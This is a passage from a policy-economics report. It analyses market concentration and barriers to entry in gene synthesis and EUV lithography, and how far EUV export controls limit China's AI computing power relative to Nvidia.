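RAND Europe cites estimates of $800 million to $1,085 million for the EU synthesis market. The upper figure exceeds Global Market Insights' 2024 estimate for gene synthesis worldwide, so the two must cover different products. A company's market share therefore cannot be calculated by dividing its sales from one source by the total from the other.

The market boundary matters most for single products. The HHI is at least 10,000 divided by the number of sellers, so any market with five or fewer sellers scores at least 2,000 and is highly concentrated, however evenly they share it. Very long DNA could easily be such a market. If a company such as Ansa Biotechnologies were the only one offering a certain length, that product would score 10,000, the same as EUV scanners. A competition agency might reject so narrow a market if enough customers would switch to shorter pieces after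 a small price rise.

Standard genes are a less extreme case. If the five leaders earned all their revenue from standard genes, they would have 70 percent of that market, and its HHI would be between about 980 and 1,370. None of the five would then sell complex genes, so the HHI for complex genes would depend entirely on small companies about which there is almost no data.

### Concentration by jurisdiction

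A measure of government control counts all the companies under one government's authority together, because one law can bind them all. Albert Hirschman devised a version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in the 1940s to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Applying the index to states is therefore close to its original use, although the merger thresholds have no meaning for states.

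The table assigns each company to the place where it has its headquarters and treats the EU as a single jurisdiction for DNA:

| Market | HHI by company | HHI by jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All lithography, by revenue | 8,100–8,200 | about 8,200 |
| All foundry work | about 5,150 | at least 5,700 |
| DRAM memory | 2,800–2,900 | about 5,000 |
| Custom DNA and RNA, by number of makers | about 30 | 1,500–2,600 |

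Grouping companies by country raises concentration sharply in DRAM because Samsung and SK hynix are both South Korean. Three companies of similar size are grouped into two countries, and South Korea has two thirds of sales. Concentration rises less among foundries because TSMC already has most of Taiwan's share and UMC adds only 4 points.

The DNA row counts companies rather than sales, so a firm of five people has the same weight as IDT. Assuming 350 makers worldwide, from an estimated range of 300 to 400, the United States has about 32 percent of them, China 22, the EU 19 and India 9. A few large legal territories contain most of the sellers. If the United States and the EU adopted the same rule and were counted as one territory, the score would rise by about another 1,200 points.

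For gene-length DNA, IFP found that a third of the providers are in China, so the index by country is at least about 1,100. Sales would be a better basis than either count, but the result can depend on which country a single company is assigned to. BCC Research describes GenScript as based in New Jersey, while its shares trade in Hong Kong. Suppose GenScript has 14.6 percent of world sales and the other four leaders have 8.1 percent each. If GenScript is counted as American, the four American leaders together have 39 percent and contribute about 1,520 points. Counting GenScript as Chinese reduces the same four companies' contribution to about 810.

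The United States makes an estimated 38 percent of purchases, which alone adds about 1,400 points to the concentration score for a law that regulates buyers. A similar score can't be calculated for a law that regulates factories, because nobody publishes production by country.

Even perfect data would not fully fix these scores, because calculating the HHI means assigning each sale to exactly one jurisdiction, and several governments can have authority over the same product through its maker's headquarters, its factories or its parts.

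### What the HHI does not measure

Competition agencies use the HHI because, in a standard economic model, it tracks the power to raise prices. In Cournot's model, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the average markup as a share of the price is:

Markup = HHI / (10,000 × e)

Here e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e were 2 in both markets, a monopolist's markup would be half the price, while the average markup among gene companies with an HHI of 930 would be less than 5 percent of the price. The model assumes identical products and leaves out bargaining with large customers such as TSMC, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of any company's profits.

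The formula does not measure whether a particular buyer can find another seller. Ten equal firms score 1,000, while one firm with 30 percent of the market and a hundred others with 0.7 percent each score 949. Under the pricing model, these markets are nearly the same, but all ten firms would have to refuse a buyer to shut it out of the first market, and all 101 would have to refuse in the second.

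Squaring market shares makes this worse because it gives the least weight to small firms. These matter most to a buyer whom another supplier has refused, since any one of them might be able to fill a small order. In the lowest estimate for gene synthesis, the hundred small companies make more than half of all sales but contribute only 28 of the 480 points.

The HHI is similarly insensitive at the top of the scale. If Canon and Nikon each had 5 percent of lithography revenue and merged, the HHI would rise by 50 points, from 8,150 to 8,200. That increase is below the threshold for the US presumption of harm, and the firms' combined 10 percent share is well inside the EU draft's safe harbour. Yet a chipmaker that ASML had turned away would have one large alternative supplier of older machines instead of two. Agencies could still object, since the thresholds are only a first filter. Mondaq's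 *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* notes that the Commission does not regard structural measures as decisive. The draft's definition of market power, as quoted by Skadden, also covers choice, capacity and resilience as well as price.

The HHI also treats every company as an independent rival. That is reasonable for prices, but International Gene Synthesis Consortium members follow a common screening protocol. If they all refused the same orders, they would act as one seller for those orders, and their 50 to 80 percent of gene sales would add 2,500 to 6,400 points to the HHI. In practice, each member keeps its own database of flagged sequences, so one may accept an order that another refuses.

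## How easily can a new supplier enter each market?

New companies regularly enter gene synthesis, usually by selling DNA that the largest providers find hard to make. Many later fail or become part of a bigger group. No company besides ASML sells EUV scanners, and none is likely to sell one for volume production before about 2030. This matters because a large market share gives a company lasting power only if newcomers can't take it away.

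### DNA and transistors

Rob Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* explains why the two industries have grown so differently. A company developing a protein drug might spend $40,000 on 200 versions of a gene. It then puts the best version into cells, which copy the DNA each time they divide, so the company can sell billions of dollars' worth of the drug without buying the gene again. By contrast, every new phone or server needs its own transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, and customers want more of them in each generation. The number sold has grown faster than the price has fallen, so the industry's revenue has kept rising.

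The price of gene synthesis fell from $4 a base in 2003 to 2 cents in 2017, according to data from Carlson (2022), so customers would have had to buy 200 times as much DNA just to keep revenue level. Carlson believed that the industry's total revenue had hardly grown in ten years and that providers had often charged less than their costs. Some did so on purpose, to attract customers for other services or to keep a large operation running for their own projects. A newcomer that has to make a profit on DNA alone will struggle against such companies.

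Carlson was probably too pessimistic about growth. If the gene market is worth about $1 billion now, it has grown by 9 to 18 percent a year since 2014, depending on which estimate for that year is right. Prices may also be falling more slowly than before. The Centre for Future Generations puts the price of Twist's gene fragments at 6 to 20 euro cents per nucleotide. Carlson seems to have counted the two strands separately to get 2 cents, which would be about 4 cents per base pair, still below that range.

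Even so, ASML's revenue from EUV scanners is more than ten times that of the whole gene synthesis market. Demand for the scanners is also still rising quickly. An analyst quoted in Mark LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* said TSMC's capital spending was expected to be $56 billion to $60 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2028.

Carlson sees data storage as one possible exception for DNA. Each computer file stored as DNA would need new DNA, so revenue would depend on the number of bases sold, much as it does with transistors. No such market exists yet on any scale.

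### Why growth doesn't always bring more companies

Carlson's argument explains why gene synthesis stayed small, but a large and growing market should normally attract more sellers. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton explains why this sometimes doesn't happen. His theory concerns sunk costs, which a company can't recover if it leaves the market. He divides them into two kinds, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000). Exogenous sunk costs are those any entrant must pay, such as the price of a basic factory. Endogenous sunk costs are those companies choose to pay to make their products more attractive, such as advertising or research.

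A simplified version of the model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product, N equal companies sell it, and each pays a fixed cost F to enter. In a standard model of competition, each company earns S/N² before paying F. New companies keep entering until that profit only just covers the cost:

S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

If S is $100 million and F is $4 million, the market has room for five companies. If S grows to $400 million, the market has room for ten, so concentration falls as the market grows.

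Now suppose that companies can also spend more to improve quality, that customers move to better products, and that each 1 percent improvement raises the sunk cost by β percent. A company will keep improving its product until the extra profit no longer exceeds the extra cost:

2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF

Dividing this by the entry condition gives:

2(N − 1)²/N = β

S no longer appears, so the number of companies doesn't depend on market size. If β is 3, there is room for about three companies whether customers spend $100 million or $100 billion. In the larger market, each company spends a thousand times as much on quality, and a newcomer has to match that spending.

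EUV scanners fit this second case well. A chipmaker earns so much from a factory that a slower or less precise scanner would not be worth the savings. ASML spends more than €4 billion a year on research and development, several times the revenue of the entire gene synthesis market. Bulk DNA is closer to the first case. Genes with the correct sequence are interchangeable, so customers will mostly compare providers on price and speed.

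The theory doesn't explain why there is exactly one maker of EUV scanners. It sets a minimum level of concentration, and a market with a β of 3 would have three companies, as the DRAM market does. ASML is alone partly because Nikon and Canon withdrew when they did. Heavy research spending also doesn't prove that a market must be concentrated. *The Biotechnology Sector*, which applies Sutton's approach to companies that develop genetically modified crops, warns against reading too much into any correlation between research spending and concentration.

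### Entering bulk and specialised DNA

According to Hovde and colleagues, scale has been the largest barrier to new companies in bulk gene synthesis. If an automated factory costs $20 million a year to run, a company that sells a billion bases a year must earn 2 cents per base to cover that cost. A newcomer with the same factory and a tenth of the sales must earn 20 cents per base.

A new supplier can still enter the gene synthesis market, as Twist did. It started in 2013 with a way to make thousands of DNA sequences at once on a silicon chip, and is now one of the five largest gene synthesis companies. But it accumulated more than $1 billion in losses, and in 2026 it was still aiming to break even on one measure of profit. Few investors would spend that much to enter a market worth about $1 billion a year, especially now that they would have to compete with Twist.

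A start-up can enter more easily by selling specialised DNA, because it can charge more for sequences that the large companies don't sell. Many recent entrants use enzymes instead of the industry's standard chemistry, which lets them make longer strands. Ansa Biotechnologies has made single strands of 1,005 nucleotides, more than three times the usual commercial limit. The Austrian company Ribbon Bio has made DNA of 20,000 nucleotides by joining shorter pieces.

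The advantage of a new method may not last long. Lucas Fluegel (2026), in *A Competitive Analysis of the Biomanufacturing Strategic Landscape and Technology Stack*, writes that Western companies lead in newer synthesis methods but expects Chinese companies to catch up quickly. Western companies also developed and commercialised the older chemistry, but GenScript, which he counts as Chinese, then rapidly gained market share.

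Companies also leave the market often. Carlson wrote that by 2022, most companies that had ever sold DNA or gene synthesis as a service no longer existed. He gave no list, but three of the five founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (Blue Heron, GENEART and IDT) have become part of larger groups since 2009. Gen9, an American start-up that may have been selling genes for 7 cents a base in 2016, became part of Ginkgo Bioworks in 2017. TriLink BioTechnologies took over the technology of Molecular Assemblies, an enzymatic synthesis company, in 2025.

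Most of these exits were acquisitions, so the factories and brands often survived. An acquisition still reduces the number of independent companies that can decide whether to accept an order. The number of gene makers appears to have grown since 2009, so new companies have probably more than replaced those that left.

Compulsory screening could make entry harder. The Centre for Future Generations points out that synthesis gets cheaper while the fixed cost of thorough screening doesn't, which puts small providers at a disadvantage. If a provider needed one full-time reviewer at $150,000 a year, that would take 3 percent of revenue at a company with $5 million in sales, but less than 0.1 percent at one with $200 million.

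Hovde and colleagues expect screening to have little effect on entry. Free screening software is available, and a start-up that works closely with each customer on a difficult sequence already learns who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Specialised DNA is also expensive to make, so screening is a small part of the total cost. They are probably right about such companies, but screening would be a heavier burden for a small provider of ordinary genes, which has many customers and thin margins.

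### Benchtop machines

Every buyer of a benchtop synthesizer becomes a very small producer of DNA. Sarah Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023) reported that central providers still made nearly all synthetic DNA, but that a new generation of machines could spread production among many laboratories. The report draws on more than 30 interviews with machine makers, other biotechnology companies and researchers.

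Providers still have a large cost advantage. DNA Script's machine costs $200,000, which would buy 4 million bases from a provider at 5 cents a base, the price Carlson recorded for oligos in 2017. A laboratory that buys the machine must also pay for supplies, maintenance and staff time. The machine therefore makes most sense for a laboratory that needs oligos the same day or wants to keep its designs private. It is a weaker substitute for buying finished genes, because it makes only oligos.

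Carlson noted that companies sold no new synthesis instruments for about a decade after 2011, and that stand-alone instruments were hard to sell for the same reasons that DNA itself was. DNA Script and others have since revived the instrument business. The Centre for Future Generations says that three manufacturers account for nearly all of its growth.

Benchtop machines could therefore spread production across more laboratories while concentrating the supply of equipment. If those three manufacturers made up the entire equipment market, its HHI would be at least 3,333, far above any plausible score for gene synthesis. A laboratory with its own machine no longer has to order oligos from a provider, but it usually depends on one manufacturer for supplies and repairs.

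### Suppliers to DNA companies

A market with many sellers can still have a bottleneck if all of them depend on the same few suppliers. Fluegel's 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found no such bottleneck in the parts of the DNA supply chain that it covers:

| Input | Main suppliers | Can buyers switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes for working with DNA | US, European and Japanese companies, with more than 65% of sales | Usually; Chinese companies make working substitutes |
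| DNA synthesis technology | Western companies lead in newer methods | Probably; Fluegel expects China to catch up |
| Machines that read DNA | Illumina (US) and China's BGI for the most common type | Yes, though special supplies are a frequent bottleneck |

The 65 percent figure is a share for three regions, so it shows that a coalition of governments could restrict a large part of the supply, but not that any one company is essential. Fluegel thinks the governments would gain little from this, because most of these enzymes are standard goods. But China's market still relies mainly on imports, so its laboratories could face delays and lower quality while they switched suppliers.

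Fluegel doesn't give suppliers or shares for the chemical building blocks of DNA, and reliable public figures are hard to find. That stage could be more concentrated than the others. For example, a buyer might count 100 independent gene makers without realizing that most of them buy from the same two chemical companies.

The largest providers often build their own production equipment, so a newcomer can't simply buy a system like Twist's. It can instead use an older kind of equipment, which costs more per base in bulk work but is good enough for a small company that charges higher prices. In *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market*, Carlson concluded from conversations in the industry that most genes sold in 2014 came from oligos made with this older equipment, and only a modest but growing share from chips.

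### What it takes to enter the EUV market

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros of research before EUV produced commercially available chips in 2019 (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). At the same speed, a company that built its first prototype in 2026 would reach that stage in about 2044.

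A newcomer could develop EUV tools faster than ASML did because ASML has already shown what works. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China would certainly be able to build the technology and that only the timing was uncertain.

ASML is also still improving its machines. LaPedus reports that by July 2026 Intel had become the first company to ship high-volume processors made with ASML's High NA scanners, which cost about $400 million each. A rival might not have to match these scanners, because TSMC considers them too expensive for now and plans to keep using standard EUV scanners. A second maker of standard scanners could therefore find customers for years.

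A new supplier of EUV scanners would find plenty of unmet demand. The analyst quoted by LaPedus estimates that TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV scanners in 2027, although it wants about 45. But a chipmaker would need to test a rival's scanner for a long time before trusting it with production, and might go back to ASML once the shortage ended. The rival would also need mirrors as good as those from Zeiss.

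### The would-be rivals

A laboratory can produce EUV light, or even print a fine pattern, long before it has a machine that a chipmaker can use all day. None of the current projects has reached that stage:

| Project | What it had by late 2026 | Complete machine? | Sold for volume production of advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state project | EUV prototype that produces light | Yes, for testing | No |
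| Langdao Silex (China) | 15-watt EUV light source | No | No |
| Canon (Japan) | Nanoimprint machine, which uses no EUV light | Yes | None reported |
| xLight (US) | Funding for a prototype light source | No | No |
| Substrate (US) | X-ray lithography machine, by its own account | By its own account | No |

#### China

The Chinese state project is the most serious attempt to enter the EUV market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made working chips by the time of the report. The government wants it to do so by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

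The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities didn't comment. Its claim that the prototype exists is fairly convincing because the sources describe the machine's weaknesses as well as its success. The dates are less certain, since people inside a project tend to underestimate how long the remaining work will take.

China would also have to get from working chips to volume production. ASML's customers took eight or nine years to get from its first pre-production machines to volume production. If China reached a similar point between 2028 and 2030 and then needed half as long, volume production would begin between about 2032 and 2035. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years.

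The optics are the largest technical gap. Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. According to Reuters, they salvage parts from older ASML machines and buy others through intermediaries. Second-hand parts may be enough for one prototype, but China would need its own suppliers to build dozens of scanners a year.

China's progress with older lithography machines is a useful guide to how easily a new supplier could enter the EUV market. Fanny Potkin reported in July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun making immersion DUV scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Five is about 4 percent of the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML expects to sell in 2026. The Chinese machines also need more testing, and analysts at JP Morgan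 Chase cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones reliable enough for high-volume factories.

Even a successful Chinese EUV scanner might barely change the concentration figures at first. If China sold five scanners in a year when ASML sold 110, ASML would still have 96 percent of the market and the HHI would be about 9,170. But those five machines would be the only new supply for a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy from ASML.

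#### New light sources

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. It produces just over 15 watts, and the company says 90 percent of its components are Chinese. Assuming that a standard scanner prints 230 wafers an hour with a 500-watt source, and that speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt source would allow about seven wafers an hour. ASML's early machines were similarly slow.

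The company expects to need another three to five years to bring the source to market. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Levi Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. A light source is also only one part of a scanner, as Tom's Hardware notes in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

The publicity may have other purposes. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that such announcements could be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects also need to show results and attract money.

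xLight, a Californian company founded in 2021, is working on a much more powerful source. It wants to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast electrons. In June 2026 it secured $150 million from the US government to build a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). It was also in talks to raise $350 million from investors, as Cristian Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reported.

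xLight plans to supply light for ASML's scanners, not to make its own, although Dina's article presents this as a challenge to ASML's monopoly. Chipmakers would still have to buy the scanners from ASML. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Amanda Liang, 2026) reported in August that xLight was seeking an agreement with ASML. If xLight succeeds, it would compete with ASML's light-source business but might also make ASML's scanners more productive.

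xLight says its laser could also produce wavelengths as short as 2 nanometres, which would print finer patterns. The mirrors in today's scanners reflect light of 13.5 nanometres, so a much shorter wavelength would need new optics and, in effect, a new scanner.

ASML has shown little interest in light from particle accelerators. In September 2026 it passed over one such technology backed by Elon Musk and continued developing its own 1,000-watt source (Shilov 2026, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*). A light-source company that ASML rejects could end up like Gigaphoton, with no scanner maker to sell to.

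#### Canon's nanoimprint

Canon's nanoimprint machine does not use EUV light. It presses a patterned mask into a soft layer on the wafer, like a stamp. Canon (2024) says the machine can print lines 14 nanometres wide, close to the 13 nanometres of a standard EUV scanner. It should also be much cheaper and use far less power.

Besides printing fine lines, a nanoimprint machine must align a chip's dozens of layers to within a few nanometres, and its stamp can leave defects when it touches the wafer. SemiAnalysis concludes that nanoimprint could in theory match EUV but has serious practical problems with no clear solution. Canon made the first official sale of its nanoimprint machine in September 2024, to a research institute in Texas that uses it for development and prototypes.

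Suppliers are still working on nanoimprint technology. The Japanese company DNP has developed a stamp with 10-nanometre lines and plans to mass-produce it in 2027. A Chinese start-up claims it can use nanoimprint instead of DUV scanners to make optical chips, which process light rather than electrical signals. Howard Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reports doubts about whether the method can deliver large volumes, produce enough working chips or make other kinds of chip.

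Besides its nanoimprint tools, Canon announced in November 2026 its first new 193-nanometre dry scanner in 24 years. Dry scanners are DUV machines that are less advanced than immersion scanners. The new scanner will compete with ASML's older products but can't replace EUV.

#### Substrate

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to run its own factories and print chips with X-rays generated by a particle accelerator. Paul van Gerven (2025) reports in *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* that the company hopes to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to less than $10,000 by 2030.

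Substrate has raised $100 million, less than half the price of one standard EUV scanner. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, Dan Hutcheson (2025) was struck by how much attention the company received with no product for sale. A laboratory machine might well print very fine lines, but Substrate would still have to align many layers, limit defects and work at high speed, and then learn to run a chip factory. If it kept its machines for its own factories, chip designers would gain another manufacturer, but chipmakers would still have only one supplier of EUV scanners.

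## How much control does the EUV monopoly give?

ASML's monopoly gives governments almost complete control over who gets an EUV scanner, but much less over who gets advanced computing power. The Dutch government has kept the scanners out of China since 2019. Chinese factories make AI chips with older machines instead, and Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Even so, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The lack of EUV explains perhaps a fifth to two fifths of that gap.

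### Who can refuse a sale

ASML needs an export licence to ship an EUV scanner to China, and it tells investors that it doesn't control the licensing process or the approval criteria. If the Dutch government refuses a licence, the buyer has no other seller. Buying through a middleman wouldn't help much, because the machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it.

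ASML would probably sell EUV tools to China if it were allowed to. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, even without EUV. Governments decide whether to block those tools, and the monopoly means they have only one company to regulate.

At first the United States had no direct legal power over EUV sales to China. It could require a licence for foreign equipment if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the value, but a US government audit reportedly found that the EUV scanner fell below that level. The first Trump administration therefore pressured the Dutch government, which blocked the sales from 2019 (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

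In October 2023 Washington extended its legal reach by dropping the 25 percent threshold for some immersion DUV scanners bound for advanced Chinese factories, so that any American part made a scanner subject to US export rules. The new rules exempted countries that control the same machines themselves. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained the licensing decision for two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, by introducing much the same restriction. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

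The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave national security as the reason, according to teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. China's commerce ministry blamed American coercion, as Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* reported.

The US and Dutch governments disagree about how much further to restrict ASML's sales to China, which consist of older machines, parts and service. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would let Washington block more of them. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China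 (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

Any government with authority over a shipment can block it. US law limits what US citizens and residents may do to support advanced Chinese chip factories, and Cymer builds the light source for EUV scanners in San Diego. The United States could therefore probably stop EUV sales to China even if the Dutch government decided to allow them.

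China has some power to retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth elements, which ASML needs for the magnets in its machines. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers. China suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States.

### What China can't buy

The restrictions on ASML's machines have grown in steps:

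| Since | Equipment | Restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV scanners | The Dutch government has never allowed a shipment |
| September 2023 | NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV scanners | Dutch licence |
| October 2023 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for some advanced factories | US licence, replaced by a Dutch one in September 2024 |
| January 2025 | Some measurement and inspection systems | Dutch licence |

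Governments sometimes allow exports that require a licence. The Dutch government licensed shipments of two advanced immersion models in 2023, then partly revoked the licence around the end of that year. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) said this affected a small number of Chinese customers. In late 2025 ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. China accounted for 42 percent of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025.

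The ban on exporting EUV scanners to China appears to have held. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared one had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). US officials declined to show Bloomberg any evidence.

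Other parts are harder to control. In 2024 ASML sold a component for chip machines to a Chinese military research institute, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. The Dutch government responded that not every component needs a licence.

### Chips made without EUV

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that works without EUV, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, according to the research group Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million into the same area. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, and expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030.

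Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in total computing power is wider. Huawei's 2026 chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's will have that of 23 million.

SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model shows why yield matters so much for AI chips, which are large. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the yield is:

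Y = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of one die, a single piece of silicon. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. The same density of defects gives these results:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
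| Nearly the largest a scanner can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

Both Ascend chips combine two dies. Switching to smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but less in each chip. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change.

The 2025 output also overstates what China can make without EUV, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The Ascend 950 should depend much more on SMIC, so output from 2026 onwards will be a better measure of what China can make without EUV.

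### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips it probably holds.

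Horinger has an estimated 105,000 or so Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is exact. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

Horinger is a poor measure of Chinese chipmaking, though it shows how far behind Huawei's largest sites are. Nearly all its chips are 910Cs, and TSMC made many of the dies for that model. Horinger also has only a small part of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a national total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including imports, smuggled chips and Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on demand, came to 2.8 million, but its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

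Chinese chips are nonetheless good enough for commercial use. The AI company DeepSeek says it already runs substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Over two hours, the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

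These speeds would suit most users. But requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, most of which DeepSeek had already processed and stored, so the short wait doesn't show how fast the chips handle new text. The figures also omit the number of chips and the cost per answer. DeepSeek's software supports Nvidia chips too.

Training a model is harder than running one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (Open Source For You, 2026) reports that Huawei has since released a model with 505 billion parameters (adjustable values) that it says it pretrained entirely on its own chips. A Huawei-led team also did later-stage training of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, according to *Huawei-led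 team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models* (Tom's Hardware). Chinese companies can therefore train large models without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost.

### How much of the gap comes from EUV?

Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough breakdown, in which the factors multiply to give the total:

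| Nvidia's advantage | Factor | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | about 4 | Huawei's shortage of memory |
| Transistors per unit of area | up to 2 | SMIC's lack of EUV |
| Silicon area per chip | about 2 | Huawei's smaller dies, probably because of low yields |
| Design, power, clock speed and the rest | about 1.7 | Engineering and other differences |

On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, transistor density accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The lack of EUV probably also lowers SMIC's yields. If the lack of EUV were the only reason for Huawei's smaller dies, it would account for about two fifths of the gap. Both figures are upper estimates because many of Nvidia's 2026 chips use an older process than Rubin's.

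The largest factor is the number of chips, which is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had built up a large stockpile, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Controls on tools other than EUV, including those that deposit copper to connect stacked layers, slow it down. EUV probably matters less, because Micron made advanced memory without it until 2025.

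About half of Huawei's 2026 chips avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory by using slower memory that Chinese companies can make. Another third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead in total computing power would be about 200-fold. Epoch AI divides that lead into a 73-fold advantage in memory supply and a 2.7-fold advantage in computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, it expects the first to fall to 11-fold and the second to rise to 9-fold. EUV will therefore matter more as China's memory supply improves.

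Software is a separate handicap for Chinese chips, and export licences don't directly control it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

### Chips already sold, smuggled or rented

A Chinese company that wants computing power doesn't need a scanner if it can get the chips. Nvidia's chips come from TSMC factories that use EUV, and other sources of computing power are large compared with Huawei's production:

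| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.9 million |
| Foreign cloud services available to China in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Three million Nvidia H200 chips, if the US allowed the sale | about 3 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

The cloud figure comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story that also forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A cloud company can later cut off a customer who rents chips. A government that wanted to force a cutoff would have to regulate cloud companies, because ASML doesn't control who uses a finished chip.

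The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A single decision to allow such exports could therefore offset much of what the scanner restrictions achieve.

Smuggling adds less. Epoch AI considered an implausibly large case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028. Even then, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

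### Has denial worked, or only delayed China?

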